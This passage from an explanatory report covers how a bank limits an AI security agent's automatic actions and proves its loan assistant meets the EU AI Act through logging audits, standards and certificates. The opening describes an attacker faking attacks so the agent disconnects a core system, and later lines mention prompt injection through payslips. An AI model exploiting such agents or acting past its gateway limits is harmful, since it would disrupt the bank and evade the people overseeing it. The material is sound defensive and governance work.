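If a faster attacker can do twice as much damage in the same half hour, *L* for the case system rises to €400,000 and the threshold falls to 43%. The rule then narrowly favours disconnecting the system automatically, which is the strongest argument for giving the AI more freedom.

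But the rule is designed for accidental false alerts, and an attacker can cause them on purpose. Someone who wants to stop the bank from lending only has to imitate an attack on the case system and wait for the agent to disconnect it. The attacker doesn't need to inject any instructions, since the agent would be doing what the bank told it to. So the bank should keep a person in charge of any action that affects everyone, and have someone on call at all hours to keep the wait short.

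Smaller actions can be automatic if ordinary code limits them. A response gateway accepts only the two smaller actions in the table and refuses everything else, including any change to the log server, the login server or its own settings. The gateway calls an analyst about each action, and the analyst confirms or reverses it. If five accounts are locked in an hour, the gateway stops and calls a second person. Triage passes on fewer than one alert an hour on average, so five locks suggest either a serious attack or an attempt to misuse the agent.

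The analysts also need a way to switch the agent off and undo its recent actions without using an account that the agent can lock.

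## Showing that the requirements are met

The bank now has a threat model, signed training data, a log and a folder of test results. Its supervisor has seen none of them and most of the board could not interpret them, so the supervisor and the board both need a claim that somebody can check.

A sound claim of conformity connects a requirement, a control meant to meet it, evidence that the control works, an assessor who examines the evidence, and a decision by somebody who is free to reject the claim. Weak claims skip steps between the requirement and the decision. An example is concluding that a bank conforms because the law requires logs and the bank keeps logs.

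### From a legal duty to a sample of records

Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically. This requirement is too general to check, so the bank restates it as a claim that could be false: whenever the assistant writes or tries to write to a case, the tool gateway logs an entry, and the bank can still read that entry two years later. The control is the gateway, which stores an entry for each call before passing the call on.

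The draft of EN 18286, a European standard on quality management that CEN-CENELEC circulated in October 2025, distinguishes documents that an organisation creates to operate from evidence of the results it achieved. The bank's logging policy and the gateway's configuration are operating documents and show only what the bank intended, so the evidence of what happened has to come from the log entries.

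An internal auditor at the bank then takes a sample. To find missing log entries, the auditor has to sample drafts from the case system and look for each one in the log. A sample of 60 entries taken from the log can't reveal missing ones, because all 60 were logged.

| Record | What the auditor takes | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts in the case system | 60 at random from the past six months, plus all drafts from days when the log server was down | A draft without a log entry |
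| Log entries | 60 at random | A model hash that is not in the signed manifest |
| Anchors | All 1,008 from one week | A missing anchor, or one that does not match the log |
| Old entries | 20 that are almost two years old | An entry that the bank can no longer read |
| Changes to the logging settings | All | A change that only one person approved |
| Planted test events | All six from the past six months | An event that nobody reacted to |

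Suppose one of the 60 drafts has no log entry. At that rate, the log would miss about 170 drafts a day. The draft standard EN 18286 defines corrective action as eliminating the cause of a failure and preventing it from happening again, so adding the missing entry would not be enough. If the gateway loses entries whenever it restarts, the bank has to repair the restart procedure, and the auditor has to test it again.

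Even if all 60 drafts pass, the loss could still be almost 5%. The auditor should therefore also rerun the query that compares the two systems, using all 1.8 million drafts from the past six months. A database can do that in minutes. The sample is still useful because a person who opens 60 entries may notice things that no query checks for, such as an input field that always refers to the same payslip.

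The auditor should not have helped build the gateway. The person who signs the final declaration needs the authority to delay the release, because otherwise the audit cannot affect it.

### Four kinds of assurance

People use "certified", "audited" and "compliant" loosely, although the words can refer to very different checks:

| Form | What the assessor examines | Who assesses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
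| Self-assessment | One AI system and its provider's quality management | The provider | A signed declaration |
| Third-party assessment of a product | One AI system, often with its provider's quality management | A notified body, which a member state has designated for this work | A certificate for that system |
| Certification of a management system | How an organisation runs its work | A certification body | A certificate for the organisation, usually for three years with yearly checks |
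| Security attestation report | Controls that the organisation has described | An accounting firm | An opinion, often with a list of tests and failures |

The best-known attestation report is SOC 2, a format from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. It is more informative than a certificate because it lists the tests that failed. But the company chooses its own controls, so a report can show no failures and still not cover prompt injection.

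### What the AI Act demands

The Act requires only self-assessment for the loan assistant. The bank checks its quality management against Article 17, compares the assistant's technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that development and monitoring follow that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, keeps it for ten years, and registers the assistant in an EU database. Nobody outside the bank has to review the system before it is used, though the financial supervisor can demand the documents later.

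Article 43 applies the same self-assessment procedure to most other uses in Annex III, such as hiring and education. Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have fully applied the harmonised standards, or specifications that the Commission issues in their place. Otherwise they need a notified body. Most of those standards are unfinished, so a face recognition provider that wanted to complete its assessment now would need a notified body. AI in medical devices, lifts and similar products follows the procedure in the law for that product, which often involves a notified body too.

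A notified body that assesses a biometric system can read the documentation, inspect the training data, run its own tests if the provider's tests are unconvincing and, as a last resort, examine the trained model.

The Act lets a bank approve its own system for judging loan applicants. Its recitals restrict outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because certifiers of product safety have limited experience with this kind of risk. That is a reasonable argument against requiring notified bodies everywhere at once, but it does not make self-assessment good evidence that a system meets the requirements.

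A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act does not count changes as substantial if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. The bank could try to use this exception for its quarterly retraining by describing in advance which data it will add, which tests the new model must pass and how far scores may shift. It is unclear whether the exception covers a model that learns only when engineers retrain it, so the bank should ask its supervisor before relying on it.

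### The state of the European standards

Since the bank assesses itself, it would like official guidance on how much is enough. Harmonised standards are meant to provide this once the European Commission has checked them and cited them in the Official Journal. Until then, following a standard brings no presumption of conformity, as the Commission explained to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions.

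The term "harmonised" causes confusion. A standard counts as harmonised because the Commission requested it, so it can be published and still have no legal effect. On 23 July, BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), an announcement by the British standards body, said that EN 18286 provided a presumption of conformity. Its citation came almost three months later. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and the start of its legal effect to 14 October 2026.

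| Standard | Subject | Article of the AI Act | Status | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 | Yes, for the parts of Article 17 it covers |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Draft; publication planned for May 2027 | No |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft; publication planned for January 2027 | No |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | 10 | Draft in July 2026 | No |
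| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | Draft in July 2026 | No |

The last two entries come from *AI Act and Standardization*. The Cyber Resilience Act is at a similarly early stage. Its first supporting standard was published on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

EN 18286 changes rather little for the bank, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that the new standard "changes everything". The standard covers how a provider organises its work, including how it controls changes, manages suppliers, monitors systems after release and reports serious incidents. Under Article 17, a bank already meets most of the duty to have a quality management system by following the governance rules of financial services law. The exceptions are risk management, monitoring after release and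 incident reporting, so the bank should read those parts of EN 18286 first. A software company that sells credit scoring cannot meet the duty this way, so the standard will be more useful to it.

For logging, data and cybersecurity, the bank has to argue directly from the law that it meets the requirements. It can follow the drafts and say so, but an authority can still decide that they are not enough.

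The Commission is meant to check the substance of a standard before citing it. Its criteria include whether the requirements are clear enough to leave no arbitrary choices and whether another person could repeat the tests. When it reviewed all the AI drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fit together. A member state or the European Parliament can also object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

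### The decision to speed up drafting

By October 2025 the drafts were so late that CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure. They asked for a small group of experts already involved in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and they allowed a standard to skip its final vote. If national members approve a draft in the public comment round and the final vote is skipped, the committee addresses their comments only in the next version.

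The objection is that a flaw somebody has pointed out can remain in a published standard, which companies then use to show they obey the law. Membership also matters more when the drafting group is small, and outsiders can't find out who is in it. In July 2025, before the decision, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the committee and that the public could not learn whom its experts represented.

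In response to concerns about the new procedure, CEN and CENELEC said that it is exceptional and temporary, that the working groups still see and comment on every draft, and that the public comment round stays open to everyone. The Commission answered the complaint by saying that writing such standards requires industry's expertise. It also cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts.

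That figure is inconclusive. The Commission holds no official statistics, the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and a head count is a poor measure of who writes the text. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration by the Commission but encouraged it to push standards bodies to be more open.

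Even with the faster procedure, the logging and cybersecurity standards will miss their end-of-2026 target. EN 18286 followed a more conventional procedure, with a formal vote that closed in June.

### The international standards

Many companies already have certificates under ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security. Its 2022 edition lists 93 possible controls, including logging, and the organisation explains in a "statement of applicability" which of them it uses. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. An organisation must set a policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities and review the results. One of the standard's controls requires event logs at least while a system is in use, but the organisation largely decides what they contain.

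ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. Nobody gets a certificate for meeting 42006 itself, but a buyer should still check whether the certification body works to it. An auditor who knows office security but not machine learning might accept a list of training data without asking where the data came from.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and its overall aim differ from the Act's. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the chance and severity of harm to people. These definitions can lead to different priorities. If a bank wrongly refuses a mortgage, for example, it might lose a few hundred euros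 in interest, while the applicant might lose a house.

Organisations that have already adopted ISO/IEC 42001 can still build on that work. BSI's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) advises them to use the mapping in EN 18286 between their existing system and the Act.

Neither ISO standard tests whether the loan assistant would follow instructions contained in a payslip. ETSI's baseline standard for AI security comes closer because its provisions cover the system itself, including its permissions and logs. ETSI TS 104 216 covers how to assess conformity to that baseline standard. A contract that cites this specification should state the version, because ETSI can revise a technical specification without the national vote that a European standard needs.

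### Turning a requirement into a number

All these assessments are limited because the system changes after the assessor leaves. In January, ETSI (2026) announced a method for continuous auditing and argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for systems that developers keep updating and retraining.

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) describes a method for continuously checking whether an AI system meets its requirements. The organisation first chooses the laws or standards it wants to conform to. For each, it identifies the quality at stake and the risk, derives a measurable requirement, picks a metric and writes a program to collect the data. The program then repeats the measurement, stores the results and updates the system's conformity status. The organisation can use the method for its own assessment,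 for an outside assessor or for certification. ETSI's worked examples are a support assistant that might leak personal data and a sales forecast whose incoming data drifts.

For the bank's logging duty, the quality is traceability and the risk is a change to a case that nobody can explain. The requirement is that every write leaves an entry. The bank should count the writes without an entry and set the limit at zero. The share of writes with an entry is a more obvious metric but a bad one, because a few missing entries barely change it. On the Tuesday when the gateway passed on 10,000 drafts and the case system accepted 10,003, the share was 99.97%, yet the three unexplained writes could be the attack.

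| Requirement | Measured value | Limit | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every write leaves an entry | Writes in the case system without a gateway entry | 0 | Every night |
| Only the approved model runs | Log entries with a model hash outside the manifest | 0 | Every hour |
| The log is intact | Minutes since the last valid anchor | 15 | Every minute |
| Old attacks no longer work | Saved injections that succeed | 0 | Every night |

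If a value crosses its limit, the status changes to "not conforming" until somebody finds the cause. The supervisor could receive the same status as the bank, which would be much more useful than a report that is months old.

Continuous auditing still covers only what somebody has defined a metric for. For example, a zero in the last row of the table applies only to the saved injections, but people outside the security team could easily misread it as meaning that the system is secure. Somebody also has to review the metrics themselves.

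### What a certificate shows

A management-system certificate shows that an assessor examined an organisation's processes and found them in order, but the organisation's product can still be weak. The bank could record that it accepts one successful injection a day, review that decision every year, and keep its certificate, because the standard requires it to manage the risk, not to reach a particular attack success rate.

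A certificate's scope can also be narrower than a buyer expects. It may cover the head office but leave out the team that trains the models. Anyone who relies on a certificate should read its scope and, for ISO/IEC 27001, the statement of applicability.

Audits are also limited by time, because the system can change after each one. If the bank retrains its model every quarter and revises the system prompt every month, it makes 16 changes between one yearly audit and the next. Even a recent certificate does not guarantee security. In September 2013, an assessor certified that the American retailer Target met the payment card industry's security standard. About two months later, intruders began stealing card details, eventually taking those of 40 million customers.

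Standards bodies would dispute little of this. The international rules for certification bodies forbid companies to display a management-system mark in a way that suggests a product has itself been certified. ETSI itself argues against relying on occasional audits. CEN-CENELEC defends EN 18286 mainly by saying that it gives companies legal certainty and turns the law into usable engineering practice, which is a narrower claim than saying that it makes systems resistant to attack. Auditing processes is still worthwhile, because an organisation that keeps no record of its changes cannot know which version it tested. But the certificate becomes misleading when a supplier presents it as a test result.

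### How much developers disclose

Buyers often can't find actual test results. The AI Agent Index (Staufer et al.) found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no public information about third-party testing for 23. Some of these companies surely run tests they don't publish, and business customers may receive more information under a confidentiality agreement, but a bank still comparing suppliers sees only what is public.

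Disclosure about the underlying models is not clearly improving. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 for what they publish about their data, models and policies. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition changed some of the questions and the set of companies, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test.

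If the bank bought a finished assistant, it would therefore have to require a full test report in the contract. If the supplier refused to provide one, the bank could not tell whether the product was bad, even if the supplier had a good certificate.

### Whether compliance reduces breaches

The evidence on whether attesting to a standard improves security comes from ordinary computer security and is mixed. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson, 2018) studied American hospitals that had formally attested to meeting a federal standard for electronic records, which included a security risk analysis. Breaches by outsiders fell at first, but the improvement did not continue the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose in the short term and fell later. Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders.

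Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme requires a short list of basic technical measures, and the British government reports that organisations with these measures in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. Some of that difference probably arises because careful organisations are more likely to join, and they may have had few breaches anyway. It still seems plausible that the scheme helps, because the specific measures it requires, such as prompt updates, stop common attacks.

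Verizon reported in 2015 that none of the breached companies its investigators had examined over ten years fully met the payment card standard when the breach occurred. This is weaker evidence than it sounds that meeting the standard prevents breaches, because investigators who arrive after a breach are looking for failures, and few large companies would pass such a thorough inspection on any given day.

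Nobody has comparable figures for AI. ISO/IEC 42001 has been available only since the end of 2023, and EN 18286 only since July 2026. Insurers may be the first to have useful data, because they see claims from both certified and uncertified companies. To compare these claims, they would have to record which AI systems a certificate covered and whether the breach involved one of them.
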